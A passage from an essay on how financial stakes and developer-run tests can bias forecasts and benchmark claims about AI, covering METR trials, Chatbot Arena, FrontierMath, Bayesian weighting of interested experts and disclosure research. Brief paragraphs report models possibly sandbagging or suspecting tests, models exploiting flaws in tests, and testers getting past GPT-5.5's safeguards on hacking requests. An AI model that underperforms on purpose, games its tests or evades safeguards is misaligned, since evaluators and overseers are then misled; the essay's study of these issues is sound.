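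| Robert de Neufville, forecaster | In 2025, that language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting | Wrong within a year, as he says himself |
| Daron Acemoglu, economist | In 2024, that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth | Too early to score |

The leaders' predictions were too high and the two low estimates with known results were too low, as one would expect if stakes and reputations mattered. But this is thin evidence, because the ledger records the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be extreme and so miss more often. Scoring predictions as hits or misses also treats a forecast that comes true three months late like one that never comes true. This gives sceptics an advantage, because someone who says that AI can't do something usually sets no deadline.

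A wrong forecast doesn't show that a conflict of interest caused the error. An expert who gave the Olympiad result an 8.6% chance may have made a reasonable judgement, since events with those odds should happen about one time in twelve. Some forecasters misread the question or trust the wrong trend. Musk gains from high expectations of AI and overestimated its progress, but the superforecasters badly underestimated it without any comparable interest. Attributing an error to a stake requires some idea of what the same person would have predicted without it.

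### Developers who misjudged their own speed

A randomised trial by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, shows how large an error people can make with no obvious financial reason. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and all earned $150 an hour whether or not AI helped.

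Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Their forecasts for individual tasks matched the actual times fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.6, so they weren't poor judges of time in general.

METR also asked 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning to predict the result, and offered most of them up to $50 for accuracy. The economists predicted a 39% time saving and the machine-learning experts 38%. Some of the machine-learning experts worked for leading AI developers and so had more to gain from a high estimate than an economics professor does. The two groups' predictions were only one percentage point apart, so that stake probably had little effect on this forecast.

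The trial was small and tested early-2025 tools on large, mature projects that the developers knew very well. Becker and colleagues warn against assuming that the slowdown would occur in other settings or with later models.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. This time METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the returning developers' time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers it estimated a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase, so neither result rules out no effect.

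The true saving was probably larger, because many enthusiasts stayed out of the experiment. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also reduced the pay to $50 an hour. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models probably speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

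The developers who did take part seem to have had some idea of where AI would help. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 12% time saving on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial one, compared with 6% overall. The belief that AI speeds up developers' work was wrong for the tools of early 2025, but it may therefore be closer to the truth for later ones, although the developers' stake hasn't obviously changed.

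People still report large gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked how much more value they produced with AI. According to O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck*, the answer was 1.4 to 2 times as much. The first trial is a good reason to treat such figures with caution, but value isn't the same as speed. A researcher who uses AI to build a chart they would otherwise have skipped may gain something without saving time.

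### Professionals judging AI in their own field

Software developers in METR's first trial overestimated how much AI helped them, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people played AI down to protect their professions. Some developers may see AI as a tool that makes them more valuable, which would give them an interest in overestimating it, and others may not have thought about their careers at all.

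Epoch AI mentions a study in which biology experts drastically underestimated how much language models could help people with work related to biological weapons. We would expect self-interest to push biologists in this direction, but superforecasters made the same mistake, and most of them presumably have no career in biology to protect. A shared failure to anticipate the models' progress is enough to explain both groups' errors, even if professional interest played no part.

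Professional forecasters now compete with AI, and they disagree about how well it is doing. Good Judgment, whose business depends on skilled human forecasters, complained about a summary of a survey asking superforecasters when AI would beat them. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that "bullish" was the wrong word for their answers and that the best approach combines people with AI. De Neufville wrote in August 2026 that AI was now nearly as good as the best human forecasters.

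Both positions fit the latest results. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a lead so small that it could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points. Good Judgment could point out that four of the ten professionals still ranked above every AI system. De Neufville could reply, as he does in his article, that AI systems held five of the top ten places in another contest that August. Their interests may well affect which of these facts they find more important.

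### What would isolate the effect of a stake

Suppose a survey finds that staff at AI developers give a 65% chance that a model will finish most week-long programming projects unaided by the end of 2028, while outside researchers give 45%. The staff's shares and salaries could explain the 20-point gap. But the gap could also arise because people who already believed in the models took the jobs, or because staff have seen unreleased models.

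Following the same people over time would separate some of these causes. Suppose developers' employees now give 65% and outsiders give 45%, but a year earlier, before the employees took their jobs, the two groups gave 52% and 40%. Then 12 of the current 20 points come from who joined, and working for a developer seems to have added the other 8. To divide those 8 points, researchers could give some outsiders the same access to unreleased models, but no job or shares. If this raised their estimates by 6 points more than those of other outsiders, inside information would account for about 6 of the 8 points, leaving about 2 for money, loyalty and the influence of colleagues.

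Parts of this design already exist. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that re-surveyed people who had answered an earlier one. LEAP plans to question its panel until 2028, and 264 of its experts and superforecasters had answered both the first and eighth rounds by May 2026. The institute would need to record when panellists change jobs or acquire shares, and the estimate would be rough because so few people gain or lose a stake. People may also apply to a developer because they are already becoming more optimistic, and the institute would then wrongly attribute to the job a change that had begun earlier.

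Random assignment would solve that problem. Researchers could adapt the experiment on auditors by giving several hundred AI experts the same file of test results, including failed runs, and asking them to predict how the model will do on new tasks. A third would imagine that the developer had hired them, a third that an association of programmers had, and the rest would have no client. All would earn more for accurate predictions. Comparing the predictions with the model's actual results would show which role biased them, and in which direction. An imaginary client is a weak substitute for years of salary and shares, so a small effect in the experiment wouldn't rule out a larger one in real life.

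Researchers would need a different test for company leaders, who may not believe everything they say in public. They could ask the leaders for confidential forecasts on the same questions and compare those with their speeches. A larger gap would more strongly suggest that the speeches were salesmanship rather than sincere beliefs that suit the leaders' interests.

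## How can a developer's own tests mislead?

A developer can mislead people with accurate test results. Its staff choose the benchmarks, the test conditions and which results to publish, and each choice can raise or lower the published scores.

*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it claimed a score of 99.99% on ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's reasoning test. The foundation measured 99.9%, but only with a particularly powerful harness (the software around a model that supplies its tools and keeps track of its work). With the benchmark's standard harness, Astra scored 63%, still well above any other publicly released model. OpenAI's and the foundation's scores nearly matched under favourable conditions, so the 37-point gap comes from the harness, not from who ran the test.

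### Choices that raise a score

A developer's own tests can mislead when the developer chooses which benchmark results to publish. Suppose two equally good models are tested on 20 benchmarks, and chance decides which one scores higher on each. Each model will lead on about ten, so either developer could publish only the benchmarks its own model won.

More computing power also helps a model score higher. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on an earlier version of the reasoning test within a $10,000 limit, and 87.5% with 172 times the computing power. OpenAI's launch post for Astra said that the scores it gave were Astra's highest at any level of effort.

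Changes to a test's setup can make a score impossible to compare with others. Reiter (2025) cites Alejandro Cuadron, who ran OpenAI's o1 model on SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark, and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported. Reiter thinks OpenAI's changes to the benchmark could perhaps be justified but made comparisons with other systems meaningless.

OpenAI also changed figures in the Astra post after publishing it. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2% by the next day. On the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark, the score for a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. Other changes favoured Anthropic, whose models gained a point or two on a health benchmark. OpenAI told Forlini that results normally vary by a few percentage points between runs and setups.

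The size of the swings makes that explanation seem less plausible than it is. The private part of the mathematics test has only 41 problems, so each is worth about 2.4 points and the ten-point fall amounts to four problems. Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same calculation for the hallucination test. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, pointed out that Astra's system card didn't even give the number of questions.

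Finally, a developer may have trained its model on material that resembles the test. ARC Prize reports that OpenAI trained the o3 preview on 75% of the dataset for the reasoning test, but didn't directly train the released version on it. This isn't cheating, because ARC Prize publishes a training set and scores models on other questions. But it makes the preview's score weaker evidence of how the model would handle an unfamiliar kind of puzzle.

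### The best of 27 versions

A developer that tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best score benefits from luck, even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose each of 27 versions finishes half of all week-long programming projects, and the developer tests each version on 20 projects. The standard deviation of a version's score, roughly how far chance typically moves it from 50%, is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 20), or about 11 percentage points. The best of 27 independent scores should be about two standard deviations above 50%, or about 72%.

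| Equally good versions tested | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the true mean | Expected best score on 20 projects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 56% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 67% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 72% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 77% |

A single version has about a 2% chance of finishing at least 15 of its 20 projects. With 27 versions, the chance that at least one does so is about 43%. The developer can publish the winning version's score without altering anything, but outsiders who give that version 20 new projects should expect it to finish ten.

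Longer tests shrink the effect. With 2,000 projects per version, the standard deviation would be about 1.1 points, and the best of 27 scores would exceed the true rate by only about two points. The effect is also smaller if the versions are all tested on the same projects and tend to fail the same ones.

### Chatbot Arena and its critics

One dispute concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena, the company that runs it, turns the votes into a rating for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions there shortly before it released Llama 4. Google had tested ten, and academic laboratories none. Developers could withdraw a version without its score being published. The paper's conference abstract adds that the developer with 27 versions then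 made one model public, which ranked second.

The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the site, and they began the study after noticing that Cohere's model appeared in fewer comparisons than its rivals. They disclosed this, but they still have a stake in the findings.

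Arena replied that the two copies' scores differed by no more than the expected statistical error. It estimated that a developer that tests 50 versions with 3,000 votes gains only about 11 points, and that the gain disappears as new people vote. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, it objected that the researchers had confused luck with real differences between versions in their simulation. Arena argued that the benchmark has worked as intended if a developer finds a version that really is better.

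The two sides disagree less than they seem to about how much luck can raise a score. Arena's figure of an 11-point gain from 50 versions implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the best of 27 should gain about 10. The margins of error on the identical copies were about 20 points either way. If those are the usual 95% intervals, the standard deviation was about 10, probably because fewer people had voted, and the best of 27 would gain about 20. Singh and colleagues' simulated gains are much larger (about 50 points from 20 versions in one passage, about 100 from ten in another), but they include real differences in quality.

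Choosing a better version isn't a statistical error, as Arena says, but "better" here means more popular with Arena's voters. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that this benchmark has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to human voters. Llama 4 suggests that something similar can happen with human voters too. Meta denied inflating its scores by testing an internal version that differed from the public one, but its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

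Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of April 2026, allows every developer to test several unreleased versions of a model. If a developer releases one of them, its score stays preliminary until enough new people have voted, which reduces the effect of luck in the earlier votes. For example, if a version's first 3,000 votes overrate it by 10 points, adding 2,000 new votes should leave the average about 6 points too high. But Arena still sends the results of private tests only to the developer, so outsiders can't tell whether a model was the best of two versions or of 27. Singh and colleagues had wanted Arena to publish all the results, and Willison complained that Arena's first replies ignored this point.

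### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Outsiders who write a benchmark can still depend on a developer. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 that Epoch was still finalising as a holdout set. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

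The mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed confidentiality agreements, and many didn't know OpenAI was involved. Under its contract, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose that involvement. Epoch asked before the November announcement but got permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December. OpenAI said o3 could solve over 25% of FrontierMath, when every available model scored less than 2%. On the same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support but didn't mention OpenAI's access to the problems.

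A forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, then drew attention to the arrangement. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors about it. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. One contributor answered that even a written promise wouldn't reassure him much, because nobody could check whether OpenAI kept it. Others noted that OpenAI could keep the promise and still use the problems to choose between versions of a model during development. It could then benefit from selection, like a developer with 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, but could run as many tests as it liked.

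Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, thought o3's score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had done its own evaluation. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reports that on 18 April 2025 Epoch published a score of about 10% for the o3 model that OpenAI had released.

The gap has several innocent explanations. The released o3 was a different model from the December preview and had less computing power available. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have used a better harness and may have tested on 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. The fall from 25% to 10% is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, but it does show that the figure OpenAI emphasised was a bad guide to the product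 it later sold.

Comparing scores on the problems OpenAI can see with scores on those it can't is a better test of whether its access helped. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* makes this comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro, a later OpenAI model. On the main set, the model solved 52% of the 237 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the 53 whose solutions Epoch had held back. On the hardest set, it solved 25% of the 28 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the 20 held-out problems. Neither difference is statistically significant. These results are mildly reassuring, but with so few held-out problems, the comparison could easily miss a modest advantage.

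Epoch AI now discloses OpenAI's funding and access beside its FrontierMath scores, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 revision that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. Nothing suggests OpenAI's involvement caused these errors, and they may have distorted earlier scores more than OpenAI's access did.

### Evaluators that sell to the companies they rank

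Epoch also took money from xAI to evaluate Grok 4. It disclosed the payment and said it had signed no confidentiality agreement and would publish the result whatever it was. Other evaluators earn far more from developers. In September 2025, Arena began selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. By June 2026, these sales were running at $100 million a year, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite Arena's rankings when they launch models.

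LMArena's announcement of the service, *New Product*, promises to evaluate every public model by the same method regardless of commercial interest. The dispute over private testing began before Arena sold anything, so these payments can't explain it. But a company with this much revenue at stake has a good reason not to annoy its largest customers, for example by publishing the scores of versions they withdrew.

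Scale AI sells training data to developers, including OpenAI and Cohere, and also ranks their models. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* argues that such a firm could favour its customers even if everyone acts in good faith, because the people who write the training data may also judge the answers. To test this, the researchers used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to stand in for the staff of two data firms. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a new model on each set of answers. The two original models then compared the new models' answers to 805 questions.

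GPT-4o preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's answers 51% of the time, while Claude preferred that model only 39% of the time. The 12-point difference roughly measures how much a judge favours a style learned from its own answers. Two AI systems are a poor substitute for a workforce of human experts, so the size of the effect at a real firm could be quite different.

These companies also criticise one another. Surge AI, which sells data to developers, checked 500 votes on Chatbot Arena and disagreed with 52% of them. It argues that voters favour impressive-looking answers over correct ones. Arena's chief executive says the two companies compete for the same customers, so Surge had a reason to find fault.

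### How a dangerous model can seem safe

A developer may prefer a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities, and which score is most useful depends on the reader. OpenAI first reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, scored 5.5% on its internal version of a hacking benchmark, then raised the figure to 11.5%. It later considered going back to 5.5% because the higher score came from a reasoning setting that customers can't buy. A customer would want the lower figure, but someone assessing what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model would want the higher one.

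Weak elicitation is the most obvious way to underestimate a danger. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites hacking tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute raised a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. A developer that had stopped at 10 million would have reported an accurate score that understated the risk.

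A developer that runs only a few attempts at a task can miss rare successes. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a network on each independent attempt. A developer that tries ten times has a 60% chance of seeing no successes (0.95¹⁰). An attacker who tries 100 times is more than 99% likely to get in at least once. If each attempt costs $50, a success costs $1,000 on average. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report this expected cost as well as the success rate.

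Refusals can hide a capability too. Blocked questions lowered Claude Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, but a user who gets round the safeguards may find the model more capable than that score suggests. Some models may also underperform on purpose. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, told GPT-5.5 that a high score might lead its developers to block its release or make it forget what it knew. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these runs its reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test, which weakens the evidence that it wouldn't deliberately underperform.

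A developer's tests can also mislead by being too narrow. A model can do badly on isolated questions about hacking and still carry out a whole attack when it has tools, memory and the chance to retry, so a developer that tests it only on such questions can't rule out an attack. The developer could also omit from its results the one test in which the model proved dangerous, unless it had registered its tests in advance, as drug companies do with trials.

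### What developers know that outsiders don't

Developers have a good argument for running their own tests. They know which tools a model has learned to use and which settings suit it, so they can often get better performance from it than an outsider can. OpenAI gives the example of "compaction", which preserves the important parts of a long task as the model works. GPT-5.5 did better at hacking exercises with it, so an evaluator who left it out would have underestimated the danger. OpenAI says it now sends evaluators instructions for getting the strongest performance from its models, and lets METR and Apollo read the models' reasoning where they need to.

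This argument deserves some weight because it partly goes against OpenAI's interest. Better elicitation makes its models look more dangerous as well as more useful. But OpenAI also asks outside evaluators to run at least one test of its models through Codex, its own coding agent, and suggests Codex as a shared harness for comparing different companies' models. A harness built by one competitor could easily suit that competitor's models best.

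A powerful setup can also make a model look more capable than it is. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take people about 13 hours. After its staff reviewed the runs and threw out successes in which the model had exploited flaws in the tests, the estimate fell to about six hours.

Outside testers sometimes get a model to do things that the developer's safeguards should have prevented. The AI Security Institute's experts built a custom harness that got GPT-5.5 to answer all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had given them. They built it with Codex, one of OpenAI's own tools, which helped them find the weakness. A developer can contribute its knowledge without being the only one to run the test. For example, the ARC Prize Foundation ran Astra with both a powerful harness and its standard one.

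## How should an outsider weigh an expert who has a stake?

A legislator who can't test a model has to decide which experts to believe. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, without first becoming an expert. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the opinions of other experts, ratings and credentials, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

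Novices usually can't judge an argument's technical premises. They may still notice that one of two experts answers every objection while the other never does. Goldman accepts this as an indirect sign of expertise, but he warns that a skilled debater can look better informed than they are.

Agreement among experts adds less than it seems to. A second expert's support counts only if that person is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. The support of a hundred employees who repeat the same internal memo therefore doesn't count. Credentials have a related weakness, because other experts award them. If a whole field exaggerates its results to attract funding, its members will vouch for one another, and an outsider will find the exaggeration hard to notice.

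Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, although it isn't obvious how novices could judge answers they don't understand. His solution is that some claims take expertise to make but none to check later. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. Novices can check forecasts about AI in the same way if the forecasts have deadlines, though even forecasters with outstanding records badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

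Goldman advises trusting the unbiased expert if there is excellent evidence that the other is biased and nothing else to go on. He cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. With AI, there is often something else to go on, because the expert with the stake may also be the one who has seen the unreleased model.

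### Discounting a claim without dismissing it

Rejecting a claim because of who made it is a fallacy. Whether a model can finish a week-long programming project doesn't depend on who owns shares in its developer. If the engineer who advises the parliamentary committee hands over the logs of 20 runs and points to ten successes, the legislators should have someone check the logs rather than dismiss her claim because she owns shares.

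If she only tells them that the model finishes about half of such projects, they are relying on her judgement. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi describes this kind of argument as inferring that something is probably true because an expert judges it to be true, and questions whether an expert's judgement deserves even that much credit. The inference is only as strong as the expert is reliable. A stake can make her less reliable, so it is reasonable to give her word less weight.

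In practice the two cases overlap. If the engineer chose those 20 logs from a batch of 60, the legislators also depend on her judgement, so they should ask for all 60.

Bayes' rule shows how much less weight an expert's word should get when she has a stake. Suppose legislators start with even odds that a new model can finish most week-long projects unaided, and an expert tells them it can. They should multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that she would say so if it were true, divided by the probability that she would say so if it were false. An expert who gains from a high estimate might say the model is capable 90% of the time when it's true and 60% of the time when it's false. Her ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 1, or a probability of 60%. An expert with no stake might say it 80% of the time when it's true and 20% of the time when it's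 false, which gives a ratio of 4 and a probability of 80%.

| What the legislators hear | Probability if the model is capable | Probability if it isn't | Their belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interested expert says "capable" | 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% |
| Interested expert says "not capable" | 0.1 | 0.4 | 20% |
| Disinterested expert says "capable" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Disinterested expert says "not capable" | 0.2 | 0.8 | 20% |

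With these numbers, the interested expert's "not capable" is exactly as strong evidence as the disinterested expert's. She rarely says it, and when she does, the model is four times as likely to be unable to do the work as able to do it. Even her "capable" carries some information, so ignoring her would discard useful evidence.

A second expert with a stake who reached the same view independently would raise the legislators' belief from 60% to 69%, but one who only repeated the first expert's view would leave it at 60%.

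The 0.6 is the weak point, because nobody has measured how often AI experts with a stake say "capable" when it isn't true. At 0.3, the engineer's "capable" would raise the legislators' belief to 75%, but at 0.8 it would raise it to only 53%. The legislators also need to know whether she benefits from saying "capable" or from denying it, which is often unclear when a developer calls its own model dangerous.

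### What an interested expert can credibly say

So far the engineer has had fixed habits, but a shrewder expert would expect the legislators to discount her words and would exaggerate to compensate. Crawford and Sobel (1982) analyse this situation in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In their model, an expert knows a fact that her audience doesn't, and sends a message. The audience then makes a decision that affects both of them. Crawford and Sobel prove that, in equilibrium, the expert in effect reveals only which of several ranges the fact falls in, even if she knows it exactly.

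Suppose the fact is the share of week-long projects that a model can finish, and the legislators initially consider every share from 0 to 1 equally likely. The legislators want an accurate estimate, while the engineer wants their estimate to be 0.05 too high. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the legislators' estimate and the estimate that side wants.

If the legislators believed exact figures, the engineer would say 0.55 when the truth was 0.50. Expecting this, they would subtract 0.05, so she would say 0.60, and exact figures would soon mean nothing. But she can credibly use three vague messages:

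| Message | True share | The legislators' best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| "Middling" | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 |
| "High" | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

If the true share is 0.133, the engineer would like the legislators to believe it is 0.183. Saying "low" would make their estimate 0.117 lower than she wants, and saying "middling" would make it 0.117 higher, so she has no preference between them. She prefers "low" if the true share is any smaller, and "middling" if it is slightly larger. The same reasoning applies at 0.467, so she never gains by choosing the wrong message.

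She is indifferent at every cut-off only if each range is longer than the one below it by four times her bias, or 0.2. Four ranges can't fit, because even if the first had no length, the others would have lengths of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to 1.2. The top range is the widest, so the legislators learn least from the high claims she is most tempted to make.

Three messages still cut the legislators' average squared error from 0.083 to 0.016. If the engineer's bias were only 0.01, she could credibly use seven messages, and if it were 0.25 or more, the legislators could learn nothing from her. With her actual bias, three is the most she can credibly use, but there is also an equilibrium in which the legislators ignore her, so she has no reason to say anything informative.

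These results rest on strong assumptions. The legislators know the exact size and direction of the engineer's bias, and both sides reason perfectly. They meet only once, and nobody can check her message. She loses nothing by sending it and doesn't mind misleading people. The cut-offs also depend on the squared losses and on every share being equally likely at the start. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the original proof but confirmed the theorem.

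A different kind of model fits better when the audience can check a claim. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a line of research in which experts can withhold information but can't lie. The audience can then learn from silence. If a developer could easily publish its score on a well-known benchmark but doesn't, the score is probably poor.

The engineer's bias may also be unconscious. If she believed that every share was 0.05 higher than it was, she would have no reason to exaggerate further, and legislators who knew this could subtract 0.05 to get the true share. An unconscious bias is therefore easier to correct than a strategic one, if someone knows its size.

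### Does disclosure help?

Sobel and Crawford assume that the audience knows all about the expert's stake, but real audiences usually have to be told, typically through disclosure. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether disclosure works by asking people to guess the value of coins in a jar.

Cain's doctoral thesis describes the experiment, in which some of the 147 students acted as advisers and the rest as estimators. The advisers examined six jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. The estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion, and guessed the jar's value. They earned up to $5 for an accurate guess. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed too high. In one version, estimators could read about this second arrangement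 in a note in large bold type under the suggestion.

| Average | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
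| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4. The gap between those suggestions and the estimators' guesses widened by only about $2.50, so the estimators didn't discount the advice enough to offset the increase. Their errors grew by a statistically significant amount, and the fall in their earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.052).

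The jars held $18.16 on average, so the estimators' average guess after disclosure was almost exactly right. Participants tended to underestimate the coins, and the inflated advice happened to push them in the right direction. But individual guesses were further off because they varied more.

The researchers therefore ran another experiment on a subject people judge better, the sale prices of houses in Pittsburgh, and published it as *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011). *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that estimators again earned less when advisers disclosed their stake. Follow-up experiments suggested two reasons. Many advisers exaggerated more because they expected estimators to discount their advice, although a smaller group held back for fear of looking dishonest. People also considered misleading advice less unethical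 if the adviser had disclosed the stake first.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make bad advice harder to refuse. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two dice games, one worth more than twice as much as the other on average. Some advisers gained only if the person picked the worse game. When these advisers recommended it without disclosing their interest, 52% of people followed the advice. When they disclosed it, people said they trusted the advice less, but 81% followed it because refusing would have looked like an accusation.

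Later research found that disclosure does less harm under some conditions. People were less likely to follow the bad advice if they decided in private or had time to think. The pressure to follow it also fell if someone else disclosed the adviser's stake without the adviser knowing. Seeing an unbiased adviser's opinion at the same time helped too, but only if the biased advice was obviously biased and people knew which adviser was which. Other experiments found that penalties for biased advisers, or many rounds of feedback, could make disclosure more effective.

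Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that the encouraging results carry over to real life. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. The discouraging results are also limited, since most come from people playing for a few dollars with no professional reputation to lose. Disclosure may also discourage experts from acquiring a stake, a benefit these experiments can't detect.

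The experiments suggest some easy precautions for the parliamentary committee. A clerk could tell the legislators about the engineer's shares, so that she doesn't have to. The legislators could read a disinterested expert's estimate alongside hers and decide after she has left the room.

### Ties that nobody discloses

An audience can't discount for a stake it doesn't know about. The best recent measurement of undisclosed ties covers social media research, which depends on some of the same companies as AI research. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from them, or published with their employees, within the three to five years that the journals' rules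 cover.

They found such ties for 49% of the papers, but only 20% of the papers disclosed any. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had at least one. Academic editors with ties to the companies also handled about a third of the papers that had an academic editor, and no paper mentioned this.

The definition of a tie is broad enough to include one joint paper with a Google employee, even if the new study is about the platform X. Such collaborations were more common than funding or employment. But for editors who had posted their CVs, the public records revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues disclose that two of them belong to a centre that has received money from Microsoft.

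*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) makes a cruder comparison. Meta's research blog names more than a thousand recipients of its grants or fellowships, but a database search found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledge Meta funding. Some recipients may have published nothing, and others several papers, so the two figures don't show how often funding goes undisclosed. The paper suggests that researchers often think their ties are irrelevant, and doesn't accuse anyone of hiding them. It also notes that some researchers acknowledged a company's money but still declared no competing interests.

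For AI, the available figures mostly count publicly visible ties. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, found that 27.65% of 58,687 papers on language processing had at least one author from a company, rising to more than a third in 2024. The field's main association didn't require authors to declare conflicts of interest, so undisclosed grants and shares would be additional. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) cites a finding that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in top journals had an author with financial ties to large technology companies.

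Better disclosure forms would catch some of the remaining ties. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes a checklist that asks about funding, free computing, access to models, shares, and relatives who work for companies with an interest in language models. Authors must answer whether or not they think a tie affected their work, so those who consider their own ties irrelevant must still report them. One author reported working for a bank, and another reported a public research grant that had also paid about $70 for access to the models.

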